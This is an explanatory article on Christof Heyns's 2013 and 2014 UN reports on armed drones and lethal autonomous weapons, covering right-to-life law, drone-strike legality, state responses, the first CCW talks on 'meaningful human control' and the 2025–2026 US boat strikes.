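# Christof Heyns's 2014 UN reports on armed drones and autonomous weapons

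## Heyns's office, the right to life and his two reports of 2013

Christof Heyns was a South African professor of human rights law and, from 2010 to 2016, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killing. In 2014 he wrote two reports that included short passages on armed drones and autonomous weapons systems. Both reports are mainly about other matters, above all the force that police may use. An armed drone is an aircraft with nobody on board; a remote operator chooses the target and releases the weapon. An autonomous weapons system, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Heyns had already written a full report on each kind of weapon in 2013, and the 2014 passages build on those reports.

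### What a Special Rapporteur can do

The Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental human rights body, has 47 elected member states and appoints Special Rapporteurs for at most six years. They are not UN staff and are not paid by the UN. *Independent Human Rights Experts* (2025), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says that they visit countries, write to governments about alleged violations, publish studies and try to raise public awareness. They cannot order a state to do anything, and their reports are not binding. They need a government's invitation to make an official visit, and in *A conversation with Christof Heyns* (Kitharidis and Baykara, 2015), Heyns describes governments that delay their answer to a request or never send one. In the spring of 2013 he was still waiting for Pakistan, where American drones were killing people, to accept a visit.

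The UN created the post in 1982, after a run of political killings by governments, but it also covers killings in war. Philip Alston, who held the post from 2004 to 2010, took its subject to be any killing that violates human rights law or humanitarian law, as quoted in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Tidball-Binz, 2022), a history of the office by one of Heyns's successors. This breadth matters because in 2013 several governments told Heyns that new weapons were not the Council's business.

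### When a state may kill

Article 6 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life: "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." Article 4 forbids states to suspend that right even in a public emergency. Heyns held that the right is also part of customary international law, so a state must respect it when using force abroad, whatever treaties it has joined.

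Two bodies of law give "arbitrarily" its meaning. Human rights law applies at all times and allows killing only as a last resort, when nothing less will stop an imminent threat to someone's life. A person's past crimes do not make him a lawful target. Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies only in war and lets a party attack enemy fighters because they are fighters. On the usual reading, a soldier asleep in a barracks is a lawful target, while a police officer who shot a sleeping suspect would be committing a crime. But humanitarian law also limits attacks to protect civilians. An attacker may aim only at fighters and at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting (the rule of distinction), and may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain (the rule of proportionality).

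Human rights law still applies during war. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that this includes the right to life, but that humanitarian law then determines which killings are arbitrary. Whether a missile strike is an ordinary act of war or an unlawful execution can therefore depend on which side of a border it hits, if there is a war on only one side.

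### The report on lethal autonomous robots

Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (UN document A/HRC/23/47), of April 2013, dealt with what he then called lethal autonomous robots, or LARs. Alston had raised the subject in a 2010 report (A/65/321) and asked the UN to convene a group of experts. Heyns repeated that request and added a call for a moratorium.

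He adopted a definition used by both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, an organization campaigning for a ban. Under this definition, a LAR is a robotic weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. This does not imply free will. Unlike an automatic machine, such as a washing machine, an autonomous one works in open and changing surroundings, so its behaviour may be hard to predict.

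Heyns then sorted weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A drone has a human *in* the loop, since a person decides to fire. A fully autonomous weapon leaves humans *out* of the loop, although they remain in a "wider loop" because they set the machine's goals and switch it on. In the middle category, a human *on* the loop watches the machine and can override it. Heyns distrusted this arrangement because robots often decide in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind a decision. Where that is so, he wrote, the human is in fact out of the loop and the weapon is a LAR.

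Heyns took the arguments for autonomous weapons seriously. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software meant to keep a military robot's use of force within the rules of war. Arkin and the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman thought that these weapons, within proper bounds, could make war more humane and save lives on all sides. Heyns granted much of this, accepting that robots do not kill out of panic or revenge and do not rape. A soldier who meets a stranger in a war zone may shoot to save his own life, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. Heyns also relayed the suggestion that states might have a duty to use robots if they came to comply with humanitarian law better than people do.

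Anderson and Waxman also answered the common worry that a country which risks no soldiers will go to war more readily. They pointed out that the same objection would apply to drones and high-altitude bombing. Heyns replied that lowering the risk to one's own side differs in kind from removing it, because war without any risk to one party becomes one-sided killing. This is not a very convincing argument against robots in particular, because a drone operator on another continent runs no physical risk either. Heyns conceded that LARs push to an extreme a problem that drones already pose. He argued more convincingly that even if each war killed fewer people, more wars could mean more deaths overall, though nobody had the evidence to say whether there would be more wars.

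Heyns questioned whether a robot could obey humanitarian law. On distinction, he listed inadequate sensors, a poor grasp of context and the difficulty of turning legal terms into code. A robot would struggle to recognize that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. Insurgents are harder still to identify, since often only their conduct shows that they are fighters, and judging conduct means judging intentions. Proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against a military advantage whose value changes from moment to moment. Lawyers assess this by what a "reasonable military commander" would do, and Heyns left open whether anyone could program that.

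Heyns did not conclude that robots can never comply with the rules. A system that only returns fire on a conventional battlefield might comply. One that has to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not, though people also get such cases wrong. Taken alone, this argument supports prohibiting some uses rather than all of them, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the weapon, as Heyns argued.

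The question of responsibility goes deeper. A robot has no moral agency, so no court can hold it to account for a killing. Someone else must answer, and Heyns found difficulties with the obvious candidates:

- **Commanders.** The law holds a commander responsible for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. A commander may not understand a robot's programming well enough for that.
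- **Programmers and manufacturers.** Victims might sue them under product liability, but such law remained largely untested on robots, and no single person is likely to understand how all the components interact. The victims would also have to sue from another country, often without money.

In *Interview with Christof Heyns* (Alcalde and Riera, 2014), Heyns added that the programmer may have finished work years before the war began, and that it is far from clear whether a court could try that person for a war crime.

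Heyns wrote that if none of the candidates for responsibility is suitable, there is a "responsibility vacuum", and the use of the weapon should be considered unethical and unlawful. He did not claim to have shown that every candidate is unsuitable, and he listed several possible remedies. States could assign responsibility before deployment, fit recorders and review the footage of every lethal use, divide liability among several people, or amend the rules on command responsibility. They could also rely more on the responsibility of the state itself, which remains even when a machine fires the weapon. He separately raised the objection, based on human dignity, that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however well it performs. He returned to this argument in August 2014.

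Four paragraphs of the report deal with use outside armed conflict. Drones had shown how easily military technology spreads beyond the battlefield, and Heyns feared that states would use LARs against suspected terrorists in countries at peace, treating the whole world as a permanent war zone. He also thought governments could use them against their own people, to suppress demonstrations or fight "wars" against drugs, and noted that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. Outside armed conflict, the stricter standard of human rights law applies, and he thought a machine was bound to have difficulty meeting it.

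In his main recommendations, Heyns asked the Council to call on all states to adopt national moratoria on LARs, covering everything from testing and production to transfer and use, until they had agreed on an international framework. He also asked that the High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's most senior human rights official, convene specialists in fields such as law, robotics, military operations and ethics, who would report within a year. He saw a partial model in a US Defense Department directive of November 2012, which barred the development and fielding of LARs unless officials followed set procedures. His proposal did not cover research. He told Alcalde and Riera that halting research was impossible because the same technology goes into the Google car. He expected the pause to end in a ban or some form of regulation.

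### How states answered

Heyns presented the report to the Council on 30 May 2013. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he said (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). About two dozen states replied, in the first debate on such weapons in an international forum. *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013) contains their statements. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, but the statements are verbatim transcripts of UN recordings.

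No state opposed further discussion, but few backed the moratorium outright. Sierra Leone and Cuba did, though Cuba's written text omits the passage in which it did so. Pakistan wanted to go further and ban the weapons, citing the ban on blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states negotiate limits on particular weapons. France said it had no robotic weapons able to fire independently and did not intend to acquire any. China asked for more study.

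The United Kingdom took the firmest line against new law. Its delegate, Chris Lomax, considered existing international law sufficient to regulate such systems and said that Britain therefore had no plans to call for or support an international ban. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, by the campaign group Article 36, reports that Britain also rejected the moratorium and was the only state to do so, but in the transcript Lomax did not mention the moratorium. UNA-UK's *UN report calls for moratorium on development of Killer Robots* quotes Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, who called the British position "meaningless and even disingenuous" because neither Parliament nor the public had debated the subject. Nash may be right, but the lack of debate does not show that the law is inadequate. Heyns's report provides stronger objections to Lomax's position. Lomax spoke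 of weapons under humanitarian law, which does not govern the use of a police robot against a crowd, and he did not explain who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing.

The US delegate, Stephen Townley, identified a real weakness in the definition when he observed that some weapons already in service met it. For decades American forces had operated missile defences, such as Aegis on ships and Patriot on land, that can run autonomously under human supervision. Heyns's own list of existing systems included the Phalanx naval gun, which detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles automatically, and Israel's Harpy, which seeks out and destroys radar emitters. He classed these as systems with "various degrees of autonomy" and maintained that nobody had yet deployed a fully autonomous lethal robot. Yet if the test is whether a human supervisor can keep up, as he proposed, a gun that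 intercepts missiles within seconds looks like a LAR. He described the moratorium to Alcalde and Riera as a pause on something not in use, which was not quite true on a literal reading of his definition.

Britain, the United States and the European Union argued that the discussion belonged in a body other than the Council. France and Brazil named the CCW, where states began talks in 2014, though Brazil also supported Heyns's panel. The objection makes sense if LARs are only weapons of war. Unusually, Russia asked about uses outside combat.

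### The report on armed drones

Some speakers in May had conflated drones with LARs. Iran accused the United States of already using LARs in Pakistan and Afghanistan, while Britain and the United States insisted that humans control the weapons on a drone. Heyns distinguished between the two in his next report, *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (A/68/382), which he sent to the General Assembly that September. "There is broad agreement that drones themselves are not illegal weapons," he wrote, and then added: "This is not the case, for example, with lethal autonomous robots." The second sentence means that there was no such agreement about LARs, not that they were illegal, and no treaty prohibited them.

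Heyns proposed no moratorium on drones. He considered the existing legal framework adequate and thought the problem was how states applied it. His central rule was that a strike must satisfy every applicable body of law at once. A strike on foreign soil must comply with human rights law, the law on force between states and, in war, humanitarian law. The UN Charter prohibits force between states, with narrow exceptions such as self-defence, and a state may also consent to a strike on its territory. Such a strike does not infringe that state's sovereignty, but no government can consent to the killing of someone whom the attacker has no right to kill.

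Humanitarian law applies only if there is an armed conflict. In 2013 states were using drones against armed groups, not against each other. Following the international criminal tribunals, Heyns held that such violence amounts to an armed conflict only if it meets two conditions. The group must be sufficiently organized, which judges infer from signs such as a command structure, a headquarters and the ability to plan military operations. The violence must also be more intense than internal disturbances and tensions. The tribunals use the word "protracted" to refer more to the intensity of the violence than to its length. If either condition is not met, only human rights law applies, and under it the premeditated killing of an individual is generally unlawful.

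This threshold weakened the case for a broad reading of the war against Al-Qaida. Defenders of expanded drone use argued that a state fighting one armed group could also strike that group's associates. Heyns answered that groups that do not share a command structure are separate, so the violence between the state and each group has to reach the threshold by itself, and isolated drone strikes probably do not. Some scholars accepted that a single conflict could extend over several countries, as long as every target belonged to the same organized group. Heyns doubted that the groups using Al-Qaida's name had the integrated command this would require, and the International Committee of the Red Cross denied that any such worldwide conflict existed.

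Even in a genuine war, Heyns wanted proof that drones spare civilians, because officials sometimes apply words like "militant" to people who are protected civilians. Better surveillance also brings a heavier duty to check who is in view before firing. He asked states to publish their legal basis for strikes, their criteria for choosing targets and the number of civilians killed. He also asked them to keep drone operators out of any chain of command that answers to an institution unable to disclose what it does, a description that fits the CIA, though he did not name it.

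## The April 2014 report to the Human Rights Council and the law on drone killings

In the first of his 2014 reports (A/HRC/26/36, dated 1 April), Heyns compared the laws of 146 countries on when police may use force. Only the last 13 of its 145 paragraphs concern armed drones and autonomous weapons. Police kill far more people than drones do. Heyns cited an estimate that law enforcement officers killed about 21,000 people in 2011, or one in every 25 violent deaths worldwide. The part on policing also matters for drones, because Heyns held that outside war a drone strike must meet the same standard as a police shooting.

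Heyns had asked UN member states for their laws on the use of force, and 25 sent them. He gathered the rest from public sources. He read only legislation, not court decisions or police orders, and did not study how officers behave. His survey may therefore make a country look worse than it is if its judges have tightened a loose statute, or better if it has a good statute but a brutal police force.

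Many of the laws let officers use any means necessary to make an arrest, whether or not the suspect endangered anyone. One permitted the use of lethal weapons to stop demonstrators from crossing a police barrier. Others gave immunity to officers who killed. Heyns also worried about a new law in Honduras that let the state shoot down civilian aircraft, because the authorities might use it to kill people in the name of drug control.

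### The test for lethal force

Heyns built his test on Article 6 of the Covenant and on two UN documents, the 1979 Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials and the 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms. Neither document is a treaty, but he considered both widely accepted statements of the law. A killing is arbitrary if it fails any part of the test, and the state has to prove that it passes every part.

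The state first needs a legal basis in a published domestic law that meets international standards. It also needs a legitimate objective, which for lethal force can only be saving someone's life or protecting someone from serious injury.

Heyns then divided necessity into three kinds, following the legal scholar Nils Melzer. Qualitative necessity means that nothing short of potentially lethal force will achieve the objective. Quantitative necessity means that officers use no more force than the objective requires. Temporal necessity means that the target poses an immediate threat, which Heyns described as "a matter of seconds, not hours".

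Heyns compared necessity to a ladder. The police start at the bottom, with persuasion and warnings, and climb only as far as they must. Proportionality limits how high they may go, even if only a higher rung would work. If a bullet is the only way to stop a fleeing thief, shooting him is necessary for the arrest, but it is still forbidden if he endangers nobody, and the officer must let him escape. Ordinary proportionality compares the harm done with the interest protected. For lethal force, Heyns required "strict" proportionality, under which only the protection of life or limb can justify the harm.

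The duty of precaution begins when officials plan an operation. Heyns's example was *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a 1995 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the IRA who they honestly but wrongly believed were about to set off a bomb. The Court found that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life through its poor control and organization of the operation, but not through the soldiers' shots themselves. The same reasoning could make a state responsible when a drone operator fires in good faith on bad intelligence, even if the operator is blameless.

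The state may not use more force against some people because of their race or ethnicity. After any use of force, it must get medical help to the injured, inform relatives, and investigate suspicious deaths promptly and independently. Failing to investigate violates the right to life even when nobody can prove the state was responsible for the death.

### From police firearms to drone missiles

The central rule comes from Principle 9 of the Basic Principles. Officers may fire at a person to avert a threat of death or serious injury, for example to stop a violent rape, but they may kill intentionally only when doing so is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Heyns named this the "protect life" principle, meaning that a life may be taken intentionally only to save another. He called it the guiding star of the whole subject and wanted every state to say whether its laws recognized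 it.

Principle 9 mentions only firearms. In paragraph 71, Heyns argued that common sense requires reading it to cover every weapon designed to kill and likely to do so, including bombs and drone missiles, and that using such a weapon is always an intentional use of lethal force. He cited no court ruling for this, but limiting the rule to firearms would be absurd, because police could then bomb a fleeing thief whom they may not shoot.

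Heyns's argument does not depend on Principle 9 alone, so a government could not defeat it by objecting that the Basic Principles were written for law enforcement and that a missile crew is not doing police work. Article 6 bans arbitrary killing by all agents of a state, soldiers as well as police, and no more permissive body of law applies to them outside war.

### A strike on a car

Suppose a government learns on Monday that a man who has helped plan bombings will drive along a certain road on Thursday. It intends to have a drone wait above the road and destroy the car. There is no armed conflict, and the country where the road lies has agreed to the strike, so the strike would not violate its sovereignty.

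The plan fails at the first step if the government relies on secret rules. It also lacks a legitimate objective if the government wants to punish the man for last year's bombing. Even if the rules are public and the purpose is to prevent the next attack, the plan fails on temporal necessity. The government chose Thursday because the man will be easy to hit, and nothing he does at the wheel puts anyone in danger within seconds. The plan fails on strict proportionality for the same reason. It probably fails on precaution too, because a missile cannot be used to warn or wound him and the government had three days to arrange a roadblock. Killing anyone else in the car would be even harder to justify.

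If the police could not enter the area, that would help show qualitative necessity, but it would not by itself make the plan lawful. The Pakistani lawyer Shahzad Akbar, whose foundation worked to identify people killed by drones, made this point at a Council panel in September 2014. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Panel on Remotely Piloted Aircraft or Armed Drones*, he said that a state may not kill a suspect merely because it cannot capture him. The suspect must also pose an imminent threat to life.

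A drone strike on a car can be lawful if the car is full of explosives and a minute away from a crowded market. Ben Emmerson, then the Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, accepted at the same panel that police might use an armed drone against an armed bomber or in a hostage crisis, though proving the imminent threat would be difficult. But no government can schedule such a strike days in advance, because the threat must be imminent.

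Now suppose the man is a fighter for one of the groups in an armed conflict. Humanitarian law then determines whether the killing is arbitrary, so the government no longer has to show an imminent threat and may attack him on his way to dinner. The government must still verify who he is and take precautions to spare civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, the death of a civilian passenger would not by itself make the strike unlawful.

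Lawyers disagree about whether the government must capture the fighter if it easily can. OHCHR's *Summary of the Human Rights Council interactive panel discussion of experts* (2014) records that Alex Conte of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organization of lawyers, told the panel that force must be graduated even in a war against an armed group. Many military lawyers do not recognize such a general duty.

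In the final case, the fighter drives across a border into a country that is not involved in the war. The Red Cross told the panel that humanitarian law does not cover a strike on him there, even if he is taking part in the hostilities from that country. Human rights law governs the strike, which would be unlawful for the same reasons as when there was no war.

### What Heyns asked the Council to do

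On 3 November 2002, an American drone destroyed a car in Yemen in the first reported drone strike outside a traditional armed conflict. By February 2014, drones had killed at least 2,835 people in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, according to an estimate Heyns took from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The figure includes all deaths, not only those of civilians.

Heyns thought some drone strikes may have complied with humanitarian law, while others raised serious doubts. Where there was no armed conflict, he thought they had almost certainly failed the stricter test of human rights law. He admitted that the legal position was uncertain in some cases, and he saw this uncertainty as a danger because each unchallenged strike could become a precedent for other states that wanted wide discretion to kill.

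He therefore asked the Human Rights Council to state how existing law applies to drones, and offered it a text that states would find hard to reject. In October 2013 the European Union had made four points in the General Assembly, and the United Kingdom had aligned itself with them:

- existing international law is adequate to govern drone strikes;
- protecting the right to life means obeying all the legal limits on force, not just some of them;
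- states must not abandon central rules to suit the way they currently use drones;
- drone operations should be transparent, so that someone can be held to account.

A government that regards all its strikes as acts of war could accept each of these points. Heyns called them a minimalist position and added a fifth, that any killing outside the narrow confines of armed conflict must satisfy human rights law and be strictly necessary and proportionate. This would have ruled out a third category between war and policing, but left open where a war ends, the question on which governments and their critics disagreed most.

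### The claim of a wider war

The United States, which carried out most of the strikes, maintained that it was in an armed conflict with Al-Qaida and associated forces that was not confined to Afghanistan. It also claimed a right of self-defence against people who were planning attacks on it. The argument for this position is serious, since some of these people lived where no police force could reach them. If a state may kill a bomb-maker only in the seconds before an explosion, it will usually be too late, and the bomb-maker may by then be far from the bomb.

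Heyns applied his 2013 rule that a strike must satisfy every applicable body of law to the claim of self-defence. He argued that even if a state has the right to use force on another state's territory, it may not have the right to kill a particular person there. This seems right, since otherwise any government could execute its exiles by declaring them a threat. At the September panel he added that Article 51 of the UN Charter requires a state acting in self-defence to report its measures to the Security Council, and that this could apply to drones.

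On the wider war, Heyns had argued that loosely connected groups do not form a single enemy. Emmerson went further at the panel, according to OHCHR, noting that many people doubted whether Al-Qaida itself still had enough of a command structure to count as an organized party. He also saw some justification for the view that the fighting outside Afghanistan and Iraq was no longer intense enough to be an armed conflict, because organized attacks on the United States had become rare.

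In practice, the "protect life" principle still sometimes lets a dangerous person get away, and the harm is much greater with a bomb-maker than with a thief. Heyns could answer that humanitarian law applies once a group is organized and violent enough. That answer doesn't cover an isolated plotter in a lawless area, against whom his test permits surveillance and attempts at arrest but rarely a missile strike.

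### The Council's response

Heyns presented the report on 12 June 2014. Pakistan asked the Council to follow his recommendation and set out the basic interpretation of the law on drones, and Brazil also supported Council action. Britain replied that existing law was sufficient and that the Council was the wrong place to discuss it, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Discusses Extrajudicial and Summary Executions and Internally Displaced Persons* (2014). Britain had already endorsed the EU's four points elsewhere, so it was objecting more to the forum than to their content.

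The Council held its expert panel on drones on 22 September. It had ordered the panel before Heyns submitted his report, so it was not responding to his request. All five panellists, including Heyns, criticized current practice. Emmerson had examined 37 strikes in which civilians had allegedly died and found that 30 required an independent investigation. Akbar cited an inquiry ordered by a Pakistani court, which reported that drones had killed 1,449 civilians and only a small number of militants in five years. Outsiders had no good way to check such figures, because the states that used drones did not disclose how many people they had killed.

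Pardiss Kebriaei of the Center for Constitutional Rights, an American legal organization, said victims seldom got a hearing in US courts because the government argued that decisions about such killings belonged to the executive alone, that its officials were immune and that the relevant information was secret. The American delegate told the Council that US operations complied with all applicable law and were as transparent as national security allowed. France said that judging military conduct under humanitarian law was outside the Council's mandate. Heyns and Emmerson both replied that the subject was targeted killing, not weapons, and that the right to life was clearly within that mandate.

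The panellists concluded that existing law was clear and sufficient and that states must comply with it when using drones. OHCHR published this as the panellists' view, so it was not the Council statement that Heyns wanted. In March 2015 the Council adopted resolution 28/3, which urged states to ensure that their use of drones complied with the UN Charter, human rights law and humanitarian law. The General Assembly had said almost the same in December 2013. Neither body decided when a campaign of strikes counts as an armed conflict.

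Heyns had more success with his suggestion that the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant, write a new general comment on the right to life. The Committee adopted General Comment 36 in October 2018, when Heyns was one of its members. It limited lethal force in law enforcement to what is strictly necessary against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. It treated killings that comply with humanitarian law as generally not arbitrary, and asked states to disclose their criteria for attacks and the legal basis for specific attacks.

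The Committee also held that a state owes duties under the Covenant to people abroad if its military activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way, as drone strikes do. General comments carry weight with courts but do not bind states, and the United States has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory. Heyns avoids this obstacle by relying on customary law.

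### The boat strikes of 2025 and 2026

The dispute resumed on 2 September 2025, when the United States began attacking boats it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and, later, the Pacific. The US government defended the attacks as lawful under humanitarian law. UN Geneva (2025) reported that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, rejected this argument in October and said that stopping drug traffickers is law enforcement. In OHCHR's *Unprovoked lethal strikes by the United States against vessels at sea* (2025), published in November, UN experts described the attacks as apparent unlawful killings on government orders.

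By September 2026 the United States had struck at least 68 vessels and killed at least 223 people, according to Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues (2026), in *United States*. Ben Saul holds the counter-terrorism post that Emmerson held in 2014, and Morris Tidball-Binz holds Heyns's former post. They and the other UN experts rejected two American claims that Heyns would have recognized. They rejected the claim of an armed conflict because there was no combat between two sides, and the claim of a right of self-defence because the cartels had not carried out an armed attack on the United States.

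These claims are weaker than the ones Heyns faced, because al-Qaida had attacked the United States and its members had fought American troops. Without a war, the strikes fail his test at several steps, whether or not the aircraft had a pilot. Saul and colleagues noted that the United States had not claimed that the people on board posed an imminent threat to life, and had indicated that it could have intercepted the boats but chose not to. That rules out both temporal and qualitative necessity. Drugs kill people, but a cargo still at sea is not a threat that must be stopped within seconds.

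The experts' objections have not ended the campaign. It had resumed in August 2026 after a pause of some months (JURIST, *UN experts demand an end to unlawful killings by the US*, 2026). Later in September, Saul wrote in a report that the strikes could amount to crimes against humanity (Martinez, *UN Report Challenges U.S. Strikes on Suspected Drug Boats*, 2026, citing the BBC). A further strike on 30 November killed six people (Ceder, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, 2026).

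### Four paragraphs on autonomous weapons

In the last four paragraphs of the April 2014 report, Heyns turned to autonomous weapons systems. He welcomed the decision of the CCW's member states to discuss them in May 2014, but insisted that they were a human rights issue as well as a disarmament one. He also repeated his warning about their use outside war. His only recommendation on the subject was that the Council keep it on its agenda, with particular attention to the rights to life and dignity, and make its views known in the disarmament talks.

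These paragraphs do not repeat Heyns's 2013 call for a moratorium. Reaching Critical Will's *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014) wrongly states that they do. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014) correctly lists one recommendation for 2014 and mentions the moratorium only under 2013.

Heyns may have repeated the call aloud, but the other accounts of that week do not mention it. It is missing from the UN's summary of his presentation on 12 June and from UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue on International Solidarity* (2014), which summarizes his closing remarks the next day. It is also missing from *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), an account of a side event where he spoke, published by the Women's International League for Peace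 and Freedom (WILPF), the parent organization of Reaching Critical Will. None of these is a verbatim record. Even if he did not repeat the call, he had not necessarily changed his mind, since he had written that he would not repeat the detailed arguments of his earlier reports.

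## The first CCW talks and the dispute over which UN body should act

In 2013 several governments told Heyns that the CCW, rather than the Human Rights Council, was the place to discuss autonomous weapons. The CCW took up the subject within six months. Its member states can add a separate treaty, called a protocol, for each kind of weapon. In 1995, before lasers designed to blind people were in service, they added a protocol banning them, and campaigners wanted the same kind of early ban on autonomous weapons. But the CCW decides by consensus, so in practice any member can block a decision.

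Sixteen states told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2013 that they favoured CCW talks. France, which was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting, had signalled that it would propose a mandate, and the meeting adopted one on 15 November. Under the text quoted in Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), the chair would convene four days of informal talks in May 2014 on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" and report on them under his own responsibility. Nobody would negotiate or vote, which probably made it easier for sceptical states to allow the mandate.

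The International Committee of the Red Cross held its own meeting first, on 26–28 March 2014, with 21 states and 13 individual experts. In *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*, a page from ICLA, a law institute at his university in Pretoria, Heyns recalls "holding my breath" at the meeting in case the military experts dismissed the problem as unreal, but they did not. He came away thinking he had underestimated how soon the police, too, would have highly autonomous weapons.

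### The meeting of May 2014

Either 86 or 87 governments came to Geneva on 13 May (Wareham gives both figures), a record for a CCW meeting of this kind. Most described autonomous weapons as not yet existing. None said it was developing them, though the Czech Republic and Israel described possible advantages. Israel argued that a machine might follow humanitarian law more predictably than a soldier, and that its users could restrict it to certain areas, targets and tasks. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban.

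The organizers staged a debate between two roboticists. Ronald Arkin repeated his case that well-designed robots could save civilian lives and called humans "the weakest point in the kill chain". Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want limits on autonomous weapons. He answered that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell civilians from combatants, and that no formula exists for weighing civilian deaths against military gain. Their positions were closer than the debate format suggested. Arkin thought a ban premature, but he supported a moratorium until states had agreed on definitions and someone had established whether the humanitarian benefits were real, a position close to what Heyns had asked for in 2013.

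Three lawyers then argued that existing law was adequate. One, Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva, assumed that computers would one day distinguish civilians from combatants, and pointed out that only human beings can be inhumane. The Red Cross objected that the panel relied on "many assumptions and unknowns". It asked how anyone could test whether an army could use a weapon lawfully if nobody can predict what the weapon will do. This objection is good but applies only to unpredictable weapons. A naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, is autonomous in some sense and fairly predictable.

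Delegates also argued about the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people when no treaty covers a case. The United States argued that the clause does not by itself prohibit any weapon, because the law would then change with every shift in public opinion. The Red Cross replied that the International Court of Justice regarded the clause as customary law and as an effective way to address rapid changes in technology. Both can be right, since a court could treat the clause as binding and still doubt that it bans a weapon that many governments defend.

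The German lawyer Thilo Marauhn held that the decisive moment for responsibility is the launch of the attack, so a commander or programmer could not escape the law by blaming the machine. ICRAC answered that the launch is no longer the final decision if software picks the target afterwards. Marauhn's rule gives victims someone to accuse, but it doesn't settle whether a court could convict a commander who launched the weapon in good faith and could not have foreseen what it would hit, a gap that had worried Heyns in 2013.

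### "Meaningful human control"

Despite these disagreements, most of the states that spoke said that people must keep control over decisions to target and attack. The usual phrase was "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 had put forward in 2013. Norway described an autonomous weapon as one that searches for, identifies and attacks targets without meaningful human control. Britain, which saw no need for new law, said it was committed to human control over all its weapons. Germany doubted that meaningful human control was a legal principle but thought it could guide the discussion. Only India and the United States seemed hesitant. The United States preferred the wording of its 2012 directive, "appropriate" levels of human judgment, and applied it to the whole process of developing and deploying a weapon.

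The legal scholar Matthew Waxman warned that a requirement of meaningful control could call many existing weapons into doubt. A missile-defence battery running in automatic mode would fail the requirement if a person had to approve each target, but almost any weapon would meet it if a person only had to decide where and when to switch the weapon on. States could agree on the phrase because it left this choice open. Michael Biontino, the German ambassador who chaired the technical session, reported a widespread understanding that humans should always keep some control, but no clear definition of it.

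The Red Cross suggested that delegates stop looking for a line between automated and autonomous weapons and instead study weapons already in service that select and attack targets by themselves, to see how armies control them in practice. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, asked whether an unmanned aircraft that loses contact with its operator should fly home, strike targets chosen in advance, or defend itself. He identified lost communications and the speed of combat as the two main reasons why armies might want to take the human out of the loop, and added that programmers were already writing the code for such situations.

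The chair's report listed several options, including sharing information, developing best practices, a moratorium on research, and a ban. Heyns's moratorium did not cover research. The report was the chair's own and was not binding.

### Heyns's case for involving both bodies

Heyns addressed the meeting on 15 May in his personal capacity, not as Special Rapporteur. He urged the delegates not to ignore human rights law. He thought the unpredictability of truly autonomous weapons called for precaution, and that the Martens Clause was designed for exactly this kind of situation. He called "meaningful human control" a "useful starting concept". ICLA quotes him as hoping to set out some of its elements in his next report to the General Assembly, but the passage on autonomous weapons in that report does not use the phrase. He said it was equally important to take the matter to human rights bodies,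 and asked for more women and more people from the global South to take part in all these processes.

In May, Brazil, Croatia, Egypt, the Holy See, Mexico, Sierra Leone and South Africa noted that human rights law was relevant. Mexico's reason was that governments could use the weapons outside armed conflict. Brazil said that the CCW talks should not prevent other UN bodies from acting within their mandates, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Human rights concerns over killer robots* (2014). The United States maintained that humanitarian law was the relevant framework because it governs the legal review of new weapons.

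Heyns had already put his argument in writing in paragraph 144 of the April report, where he treated autonomous weapons as both a disarmament and a human rights issue and cited the use of drones outside armed conflicts as a warning. He argued that both disarmament and human rights bodies should be involved, because either one acting alone would lack the other's perspective and states would be less likely to find a lasting solution.

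Heyns took this further in his August report. In paragraph 87 he asked human rights and disarmament bodies to follow and engage with each other's work, and in paragraph 89 he called for one coherent approach to war and policing, covering both lethal and less lethal weapons. The CCW talks used the term "lethal" autonomous weapons. Heyns had also used the word in 2013 but now dropped it because it excluded police weapons meant to stop people without killing them. He also answered the objection that the Council should not spend time on weapons nobody was using. The General Assembly resolution that created the Council requires it to help prevent human rights violations, which means acting before they happen.

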